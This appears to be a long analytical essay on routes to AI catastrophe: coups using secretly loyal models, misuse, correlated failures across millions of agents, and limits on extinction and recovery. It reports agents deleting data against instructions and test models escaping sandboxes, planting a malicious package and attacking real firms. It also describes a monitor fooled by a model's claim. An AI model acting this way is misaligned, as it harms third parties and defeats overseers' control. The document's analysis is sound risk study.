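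Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the most detailed case for this danger in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They start from the premise that nobody has ever been able to seize or hold a country alone. A leader needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and many other people to go along, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would no longer need these people's consent.

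They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train models to serve them, and the models might behave normally for years while governments and armies came to depend on them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers while everyone else had weaker ones.

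A secret loyalty resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that a person plants the hidden goal on purpose. The argument therefore does not depend on training producing such goals by accident. A safety team that is good at finding accidental flaws might still miss one that a colleague had carefully hidden.

This argument assumes much more capable AI than the argument about terrorists does. Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with AI that is more broadly capable than humans, and a coup without human supporters would require machines that can fight, govern and keep a country supplied. The argument therefore still relies on most of the classical case's claim about competence, but not on its claim about misaligned goals. Weaker systems could still help an existing government strengthen its control. Anthropic's cases of misuse include surveillance systems that people had built to identify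 and monitor dissidents.

Whether such a regime could become permanent is less clear. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rates a stable worldwide totalitarian state as low in plausibility but moderate to high in severity. He thinks somewhat more authoritarian government is likelier, and that war is the greater danger because it has clearer routes to mass destruction. He says his ratings rest on intuition. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides or a foreign enemy won. Obedient machines would not change sides, and the dictator's death would not end the regime if they kept enforcing the dictator's orders. But foreign enemies would have AI too, unless one group already controlled the whole world.

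The two kinds of misuse call for conflicting remedies. Restricting access to a powerful model means fewer terrorists can use it, but it gives those who still have access a greater advantage. Bostrom's remedy raises the same problem in a more extreme form, because he argues that full protection against a technology that lets anyone commit mass murder would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. In one of Martin's totalitarian scenarios, a government introduces surveillance for this purpose and then gradually extends it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that several institutions share access to the most capable systems, and that outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties. More modest measures against terrorism carry less of this danger. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would need their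 own machines.

### Would the AI be dangerous without the user?

Misuse can seem like a distraction if the concern is human extinction. A person who wanted to kill everyone would need extraordinary help, and an AI able to provide it might be dangerous even if no one asked it to do harm. On this view, misuse matters for smaller disasters, but once an AI could help someone end humanity, its own goals would matter at least as much.

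Dangerous abilities don't always come together. A program as narrow as the chess engine Stockfish, but superhuman at designing diseases, would have no aims of its own, yet it could make a single malicious biologist much more dangerous.

However, the biologist would have to do everything else, including making the disease, spreading it and avoiding arrest. The more of this work the AI took over, the more it would need to plan and to understand people, and the closer it would come to Carlsmith's description. The general-purpose models in the uplift studies also tend to improve at biology, programming and planning together. So the objection is strong against misuse as a separate route to extinction. It is much weaker at Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population, because five people with a narrow tool might kill that many if the disease were bad enough. Whether any pandemic could kill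 everyone is a question more about biology and human survival than about AI.

The objection also confuses the ability to do harm with a tendency to do it. An AI could be capable enough to help kill millions and still do only what its user asked. Such a system would be safe with most users but very dangerous with a few. If developers solved the alignment problem only in the sense of making AI obedient, they would remove the danger in the classical case but leave the danger of misuse unchanged, or make it worse. They would also have to build systems that refuse some orders, no matter who gives them.

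Misuse is likely to become possible earlier as well, since an AI that needs a person's help is easier to build than one that needs none. But the person is also a weakness in the plan, because they can direct only so many machines at once and have to buy materials, recruit helpers and keep quiet about it for months. Police and intelligence agencies have long experience of catching people at these steps, whereas nobody has comparable experience of finding a hostile goal inside a neural network.

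## Can unreliable AI cause disaster through wide use?

Even mediocre AI can cause a disaster by accident, without the intent to harm that misuse involves. This argument depends on the number of AI systems in use and people's reliance on them, rather than on the superhuman ability assumed in the classical case. An AI office assistant that deletes the wrong files may inconvenience only its owner, but if ten million assistants do it in the same hour, banks, hospitals and shops may all stop working, with nobody free to help.

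The danger depends on how often the systems fail, but even more on whether they fail together.

### One flaw in a million agents

Suppose a million AI agents are at work, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. On average, 100 fail each day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999), or about 10, so between 80 and 120 agents fail on roughly 95% of days. The chance that all million fail on the same day is then effectively zero.

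Now suppose the agents share a flaw, perhaps in the model they all run on, and something triggers it on one day in 10,000. Each agent is as reliable as before, and the average is still 100 failures a day, but all the agents now fail on the same day, about once every 27 years.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 100 | 100 |
| Failures on a normal day | 80 to 120 | 0 |
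| Worst day in about 27 years | About 140 | 1,000,000 |

The agents with the shared flaw will usually have the better safety record. They have a 69% chance of running for ten years without a failure, so a buyer who looked only at past performance would probably choose them.

Shared failures may also do far more harm in the long run than independent ones, because society can cope with 100 broken agents by using the ones that still work. If harm rises with the square of the number of agents that fail in a day, ten times as many failures do a hundred times the harm, and the shared flaw would cause about 10,000 times as much harm on average as the independent failures. Real systems fall between the two cases, but they may have many flaws in common. With 50 shared flaws, each as rare as this one, one of them would cause a mass failure about every 200 days.

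Software with no intelligence has already caused widespread disruption because it ran on millions of important computers. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most of the computers were working again within about a week.

### Normal accidents

The calculation leaves out how one failure can cause another. The sociologist Charles Perrow examined this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each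 fault was small, and the operators' decision made sense given what they could see.

Perrow blamed two features of the plant. *Interactive complexity* means its parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot observe. *Tight coupling* means it has so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both features, serious accidents are "normal", meaning rare but unavoidable. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. He thought society should give up nuclear power.

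AI agents that order stock, book lorries and pay invoices may affect each other through prices and messages in ways that nobody planned, and much faster than people can check. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash behaved like this. But people can build in ways to slow such systems down. After the crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading for any share whose price moves too fast.

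Perrow's theory is hard to test because it does not specify how complex a system has to be for an accident to be inevitable, or how long the accident will take to happen. Commercial flying is fairly complex and tightly coupled, yet it has become much safer over the decades. The theory explains well how small faults combine, but it is weaker evidence that disaster is inevitable.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, lists risks from the organisations that build AI as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, races between developers, and AIs that escape control. The paper cites the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven, even though NASA had plenty of experts and no wish to harm anyone. An AI company might similarly leak a dangerous model or disable a safeguard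 by mistake.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend a culture in which staff question decisions and report problems, along with several layers of defence. They use the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer has holes but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 0.1% get past all three, but if they all miss the same errors, 10% get through.

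### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several companies' models does less to prevent widespread failure if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

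Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Competition to build the best model could therefore give the leading models more similar faults.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The questions also come from a test whose answer key contains errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer appear to have made the same mistake. This affects accurate models most because they make few real mistakes.

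Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by an AI model. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but an applicant whom the models wrongly rank too low has few employers left to try.

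An employer may have good reason to choose the same model as everyone else. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring system can look best to each user even when less accurate, independent judgments would be better for society. The paper also cites later work that found a shared system can benefit some applicants by helping them find jobs that suit them.

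The correlation seems even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. However, any two forecasters' errors can correlate because the same outcomes surprise both of them. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The result is consistent with a monoculture, but a comparison with independent human forecasters would be more informative.

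The practical danger is that people take agreement between AI agents as confirmation. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that when several agents built on similar models make the same mistake, their agreement looks like successful checking. The institute advises companies to treat unanimous answers to unclear questions as a possible warning sign, and to include checks by people and by fixed rules.

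A million agents with the same weakness are usually doing different things, so they will all fail on the same day only if something presents them with the same problem at once. It could be a software update, an unusual event in the news, or a malicious message that spreads from one agent to the next.

### Are the errors random or consistent?

Copies of one model will fail alike only if the model's mistakes are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

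error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the random part. If researchers ask a model the same question 30 times and it always picks the same wrong answer, its error is all bias. If it picks a different answer almost every time, much of its error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. For example, if bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.06, error-incoherence is 0.6.

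Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how very capable AI is likely to fail. It could pursue the wrong goal, as in the classical case, and go wrong in the same direction every time, or it could be a "hot mess" and do things that serve no goal. Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the team, had long expected the second kind of failure, and had already written in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* that he thought AIs would become less coherent as they became smarter.

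The team tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Longer-than-average attempts had more random errors than shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

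The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of their errors stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

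Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. In their blog summary, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the reactor melts down.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with what people normally mean by the word. It measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever made a mistake. A broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew in most of the experiments, and that none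 of the experiments can show how a superintelligence would behave.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the finding about long reasoning. A short chain of reasoning may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the random share combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

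In a reply, the paper's team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein defended the general approach, saying he expects simple measurements of how errors change with scale to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The critics are right that the results on model size are too mixed to support a forecast. The link between long tasks and random errors is better supported, at least for the models tested.

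If that link holds, it is partly good news for a world with millions of agents. Random errors resemble the independent failures in the calculation, and people can reduce them by running several copies and combining the answers. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* but does not change the bias. In the example above, averaging six answers would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.05. Averaging more answers could not bring the error below 0.04, because all the copies share the same bias.

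Averaging is of little use once an agent has sent a payment or deleted a database, because it cannot go back and try again. A hard enough problem could also make every copy fail on the same day, and a hospital relying on those copies would be little better off if each made a different mistake.

### When people are the weak point

In most stories about AI takeover, the AI has to be brilliant because its human opponents are reasonably competent. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Kendiukhov (2026) thinks writers write the stories this way to persuade sceptics that even a sensible civilisation could lose. Kendiukhov suggests asking whether a moderately intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe in a civilisation that handles new technology badly.

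In one example, AIs work with human sympathisers on a deadly virus. The research is slow, and some of it appears on public blogs and forums. The people who are worried can't stop it, and those who could are busy or think the fears are exaggerated. In other examples, a ministry tells a company to turn off its safety filters because they are hurting industry, or a company leaves out a safety method because it would raise costs by 2%.

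Kendiukhov supports the argument with a list of real blunders. In one, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of a model's reward. The people rating its answers had given sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The staff were asleep and found out only when training had finished. These blunders show that expert organisations can be careless, but not that governments would ignore a virus project whose members were describing it online, since police forces act on much weaker evidence of terrorism.

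Kendiukhov describes the AIs in this argument as slightly above human level in the relevant fields and able to do new scientific work. The argument therefore lowers the ability needed for a catastrophe, but still requires AIs more capable than an ordinary unreliable assistant. Some readers also thought a disaster caused by clumsy AI was more likely to halt AI development than to kill everyone.

The software developer Matthew Honnibal calls disaster through general carelessness the "clownpocalypse". *Slopworld 2035*, a story about AI that is less intelligent than people, takes the idea furthest. Companies replace architects, air traffic controllers and scientists with chatbots that are cheap and bad at the work. The remaining experts spend their time patching errors, until an AI warning system mistakes a bunch of balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The story's author calls this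 scenario very unlikely. As in Critch's flash war, most of the destructive power comes from the weapons, and people have to connect the AI to them first.

Herd (2025), in *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter*, uses a version of the Peter Principle to explain why people would give important jobs to AI that is bad at them. The Peter Principle is the rule that organisations promote employees until they reach a job they can't do. Similarly, when AI agents make money at one kind of work, other businesses try them on something slightly harder. Agents therefore keep working just beyond the point where they are reliable, even as they improve.

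A reader objected that a company can quietly withdraw an AI that performs badly, without the awkwardness of demoting a person. Herd replied that an agent that does half of a job may be worth keeping despite its mistakes, and that managers who have dismissed their staff will not want to admit an error. Herd also expects agents to make more alarming mistakes in real use than in tests, because they will meet many situations that testers didn't think of.

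Unlike Kendiukhov, Herd expects the blunders to do some good. Frequent, visible mistakes would frighten the public, which could bring tighter rules and more money for safety research. This is plausible for the scattered, daily failures in the table's first column, but a rare failure of every system at once would give no such warning.

### What went wrong in 2025 and 2026

Most incidents so far have involved agents with too much access and poor judgment. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live business database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user later recovered the data. Kendiukhov reports that an agent belonging to a director of AI alignment at Meta began deleting her email, and that she had to run to her computer to stop it. Another agent at Meta posted bad technical advice, and an employee who followed it temporarily exposed sensitive data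 to colleagues who were not authorized to see it.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes the rapid adoption of OpenClaw, a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, after its release in November 2025. In February 2026, an attacker tampered with a programming tool called Cline, causing a small common-cause failure. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) reports that the altered tool installed OpenClaw with full access on about 4,000 machines before anyone noticed. The tool did not copy itself from machine to machine, as a worm does, but Lemmer-Webber expected an AI worm to appear soon.

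The most serious cases came from AI companies' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. According to Willison (2026), one of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test it was taking. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems, involving six runs in total, or about one in 23,500.

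A fourth case turned up later, and in September Anthropic published an assessment of all four. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but in all four cases they did, because one outside partner had set up the tests wrongly.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found a disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but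 stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

The damage was stolen data, deleted records and compromised accounts, which is serious for the victims but far short of a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

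These models were good at breaking into computers but bad at judging whether they should. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 kept explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer, the model continued to attack and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

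The errors were also fairly consistent, which fits poorly with the idea of a hot mess. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in all four runs. When Anthropic recreated the situation Mythos 5 had faced, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran parts of its test. If a million copies of such a model faced the same misleading situation, most might make the same mistake.

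One test showed how an AI monitor can share the faults of the model it checks. When Anthropic ran newer monitoring systems on the old records, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a system that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claim that the internet was only a simulation.

One objection is that ordinary security would have prevented these incidents. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls the OpenAI case a failure of containment and argues that the basic security practices of the past thirty years still determine the outcome. McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells security products, but Anthropic also believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Kendiukhov could reply that the incidents happened even though the companies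 already knew about these practices.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that ordinary precautions will be enough. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning those methods into products, and from the still slower change in how people and organisations work. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it.

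They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes could kill people. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make buyers and regulators cautious. But the example also weakens their argument, because many American hospitals were already using the program when outside researchers measured how badly it worked.

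Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies generally have good reasons to prevent accidents. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo built a strong safety record and did well, while Uber and Cruise had serious accidents and later gave up. Where market incentives are not enough, governments can regulate each industry separately, as they already do for aircraft and medicines. Engineers can also limit an AI system's permissions, monitor it and design it to fail safely.

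They prefer building *resilience*, the ability to absorb harm and recover, over restricting who can have powerful AI. Nobody can foresee every failure, but backups, spare capacity and well-protected networks help against many kinds. The CrowdStrike failure supports their view, since millions of computers crashed at once but society recovered within days. So do the incidents of 2025 and 2026, in which people found the problem and limited the damage.

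Their argument works best for industries such as aviation, which have inspectors and companies that can be sued. It works less well for agents like OpenClaw, which anyone can install in minutes without a regulator's approval. Each user takes a small risk with a private computer, but some of these computers belong to people who run hospitals, power companies and software libraries. An agent can therefore reach a critical system even if nobody decided to use AI there.

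Slow adoption also helps mainly because people can learn from early mistakes, but a shared flaw may not cause any early mistakes. Engineers can partly solve this by releasing software in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its failure. If 1% of the million agents receive an update a day before the rest, a flaw that appears immediately will disable only 10,000 of them. This trial would not reveal a flaw that appears only on a certain date or in response to a certain message.

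## Would such a catastrophe be existential?

Writers on AI use "catastrophic" for anything from a bad industrial accident to the death of everyone. SB 53, California's law on leading AI models, sets one of the lowest thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage to property (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier draft set the figure at 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The Kiowa County Press reported that New York's legislature also chose 100 in a similar bill.

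*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic only if it could kill at least 100 million people or cause something comparably bad. Sotala and Bostrom use different thresholds, one lower and one higher.

| Threshold | Deaths required | Other ways to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | More than 50, counting serious injuries | Over $1 billion of property damage |
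| Sotala's catastrophic risk | 10 million | None |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 100 million | Comparable moral harm |
| Bostrom's "devastation" | About 1.2 billion | World economy halved for over ten years |
| Human extinction | About 8 billion | None |

Even 100 million deaths would leave almost 99% of the world's people alive. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of humanity and did not come close to ending civilisation.

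An argument can therefore succeed at one threshold and fail at the next. AI agents already carry out computer attacks that used to take a skilled team, so it is easy to imagine such an attack doing a billion dollars of damage. To kill 100 million people, an attack would probably have to cut off power and food across much of the world for months. Killing everyone would also require a way to kill people who have never depended on a power grid.

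The thresholds also cover different kinds of harm. California's law counts only single incidents in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Gradual disempowerment could never qualify, even if it were permanent, and a million AI office assistants all making the same unintended mistake might not either. The low threshold still makes sense for this law, which mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents.

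Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include slow collapse and gradual takeover among their five routes to catastrophe. Another is preventive war, in which a government attacks a rival because it believes the rival is about to build an AI that could dominate the world. This route requires hardly any ability from the AI, because the government only has to expect that the AI will be that powerful.

Some philosophers think the last row of the table matters far more than the others. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* cites Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be much worse than the death of even 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. On this view, whether anyone survives and rebuilds matters more than how many die.

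### What makes a disaster permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 paper by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, sets out what has to happen between a dangerous event and a permanent loss:

1. An AI system does something dangerous, or a person does so with its help.
2. The action has serious effects in the outside world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to stop them fail.
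5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
6. People cannot preserve or rebuild what they need.

Each step in the argument needs its own evidence. For example, there is good evidence that failures can spread. A power cut can stop the telephones, which delays the repair crews and makes the power cut longer. People may have all the spare parts and engineers they need but no way to get them to the right place. This evidence does not show that people could never rebuild.

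The final step in the argument depends on the kind of permanent loss. For extinction, the disaster must reach every group of people on Earth. For an irreversible collapse, survivors must permanently lose the ability to rebuild. A dark age of several centuries would not qualify if people eventually recovered, even without recreating today's governments or technology. For permanent disempowerment, people must have no realistic way to regain their influence.

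The Sienickis combine these possibilities in a simple formula:

chance of an existential outcome = *C* × (1 − *Q*) + *G*

*C* is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids all three kinds of permanent loss after such a catastrophe. *G* is the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. No estimates are given, but suppose that *C* is 10%, *Q* is 95% and *G* is 1%. The total chance of a permanent loss is 1.5%, and most of it comes from *G*. If *Q* were only 50%, the total would be 6%. Arguments about misuse, accidental war and shared flaws mostly concern *C*, whereas gradual disempowerment mostly concerns *G*. Someone who accepts a high *C* can still think existential risk is low if they also think *Q* is high and *G* is low.

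*Q* can be misleading on its own. If ten of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, and one of those ten catastrophes is permanent, *Q* is 90%. If better safety work prevented eight of the nine recoverable catastrophes, *Q* would fall to 50%, although the world would be much safer.

### Could it reach everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a small team that asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team expected to find that it could not, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. The team examined three threats:

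- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and cold would probably leave survivors.
- **Disease.** A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of germs might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them.
- **Heating.** Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could. That is less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year.

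The team concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, though not impossible. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

These requirements reintroduce many of the classical case's assumptions, including a hostile goal, long concealment and independence from human labour. Human attackers could supply the goal and do some of the persuading, so misuse would require less of the AI. But the attackers or the AI would still have to find isolated survivors in a world without working transport.

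The claim about accidents is less secure, because the team looked at only three threats. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. They feared that the bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If they were right, the bacteria might keep spreading without anyone directing them, whether they were released deliberately or by mistake. An AI that helped to make them would not need any of Vermeer's four abilities.

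If a disaster killed most people, the survivors might still die out. In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez considered how likely this is within about a generation. She judged extinction "exceedingly unlikely" after the death of half the population, and very unlikely after the death of 90%, even with ruined infrastructure and a severe change in climate. With 99.99% dead and about 800,000 people left, she still thought it fairly unlikely. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

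In her account, survivors could live on leftover food and other supplies for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm and fish. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Very small groups can recover too, since today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But general toughness can't replace local knowledge. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had long lived.

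In a simple calculation, Rodriguez also supposes that eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds, the chance is 45%, although it is hard to believe that a group that large would be so likely to die out.

The calculation depends on the survivor groups' fates being independent, just as the safety of a million AI agents depends on their failures being independent. Drought and local wars would strike different groups at different times, but a disease that lived on in animals, or an enemy searching for survivors, could threaten them all. Rodriguez acknowledges that extinction would be more likely if the groups' fates were linked. Her estimates are therefore more reassuring about disasters that end than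 about threats that continue.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez's estimates cover survival but not recovery. There is less research on whether a new industrial civilisation would follow. Much of the easily reached coal and oil would be gone, but survivors would have libraries, machines to copy and refined metal in the ruins.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models how civilisations collapse and recover, and assumes that people can prepare in advance to shorten the delay before a recovery and make it more complete. They could leave "recovery kits" of essential knowledge about farming, medicine and power generation, or store seeds, as the Svalbard vault in the Arctic does with more than a million samples. But survivors would have to find these stores, and could then take a long time to understand them. The model helps to show what would speed up a recovery, but nobody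 can check its assumptions against a real case, because no modern global civilisation has collapsed.

Recovery also depends on who else is left. Epidemics that arrived with Europeans killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. The survivors' descendants are alive today, but colonists took most of the land and political power while those societies were at their weakest. Survivors of an AI disaster might rebuild slowly and on their own terms if they faced no rival. Their prospects would be much worse if a hostile state, or AI systems that could maintain themselves, had also come through intact.

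### Disasters that stop themselves

Sceptics' best argument here is that AI depends on one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and a disaster big enough to threaten civilisation would probably break it. A superintelligent AI could build its own power stations and chip factories before it attacked, but a less capable one would be more likely to destroy the infrastructure it needs to run.

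A reader commenting on *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* objected that many possible disasters would disrupt chip factories or research laboratories but leave people alive. In the reader's example, AI programs become good at hacking but not at writing secure code. The internet fills up with scams, viruses and plausible nonsense, and hidden flaws in common software let strangers steal computing power. Nobody knows which new chips they can trust. People return to paper and ink, chip production mostly stops, and AI development stops with it. This would be a terrible setback, but people would still be in charge.

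*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a related case against extinction by a rogue superintelligence. Like Karnofsky's AIs, the superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could do every job its hardware depends on, from mining metals to laying cables. Each major step toward that point would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene. The decision to build autonomous weapons would be another chance, because an AI can't use them to kill huge numbers of people unless governments build them.

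Richards and colleagues accept that AI could kill millions by accident, and add that flawed systems are more likely to do this than brilliant ones. They also argue that extinctions in nature do not depend on intelligence. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this example against the idea that a cleverer species naturally destroys a less clever one. But the example also supports Critch and Krueger's view that something without hostile aims can make a planet unlivable. The main difference is that Devonian animals could neither recognise what was happening nor stop the plants from spreading.

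The checkpoints offer less protection against other routes. An AI's dependence on people would deter it only if it could understand that dependence and plan accordingly. That dependence would not deter a terrorist or prevent an accident in a missile warning system. A broken supply chain would not stop every kind of harm either, since a disease designed with AI would keep spreading after the computers had shut down. The checkpoints also work only if people use them, and in Critch's production web, companies have a strong reason to keep automating because each new step makes money for those that take it.

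Even so, the self-limiting objection is persuasive for accidents caused by unreliable software. If the harm comes from AI systems that keep malfunctioning, it should shrink as those systems fail or people shut them down. The exceptions are accidents that start something that can continue without AI, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.

### Permanent loss without a disaster

The objection does not apply to gradual disempowerment, because in that scenario the chip factories keep working and the economy may grow. Vermeer's list of four abilities does not apply either, because he drew it up for extinction.

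A country might keep the legal right to switch off its AI systems but be unable to use that right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation can have the authority and the physical means to stop a system, but no other way to provide the services that depend on it. If AI ran a country's hospitals, banks and power grid, and nobody remembered how to run them by hand, switching it off could itself be the catastrophe. This dependence would also lower *Q*, because people who had lost practical skills would cope less well when the machines failed for some other reason.

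But dependence on AI is not necessarily permanent. A hospital can go back to working without AI if it keeps trained staff and practises regularly. To show that disempowerment would be permanent, someone would have to explain why every country would lose the ability to manage without AI and why none could rebuild it. The loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe would explain much of this, but only if AI can replace people almost everywhere.

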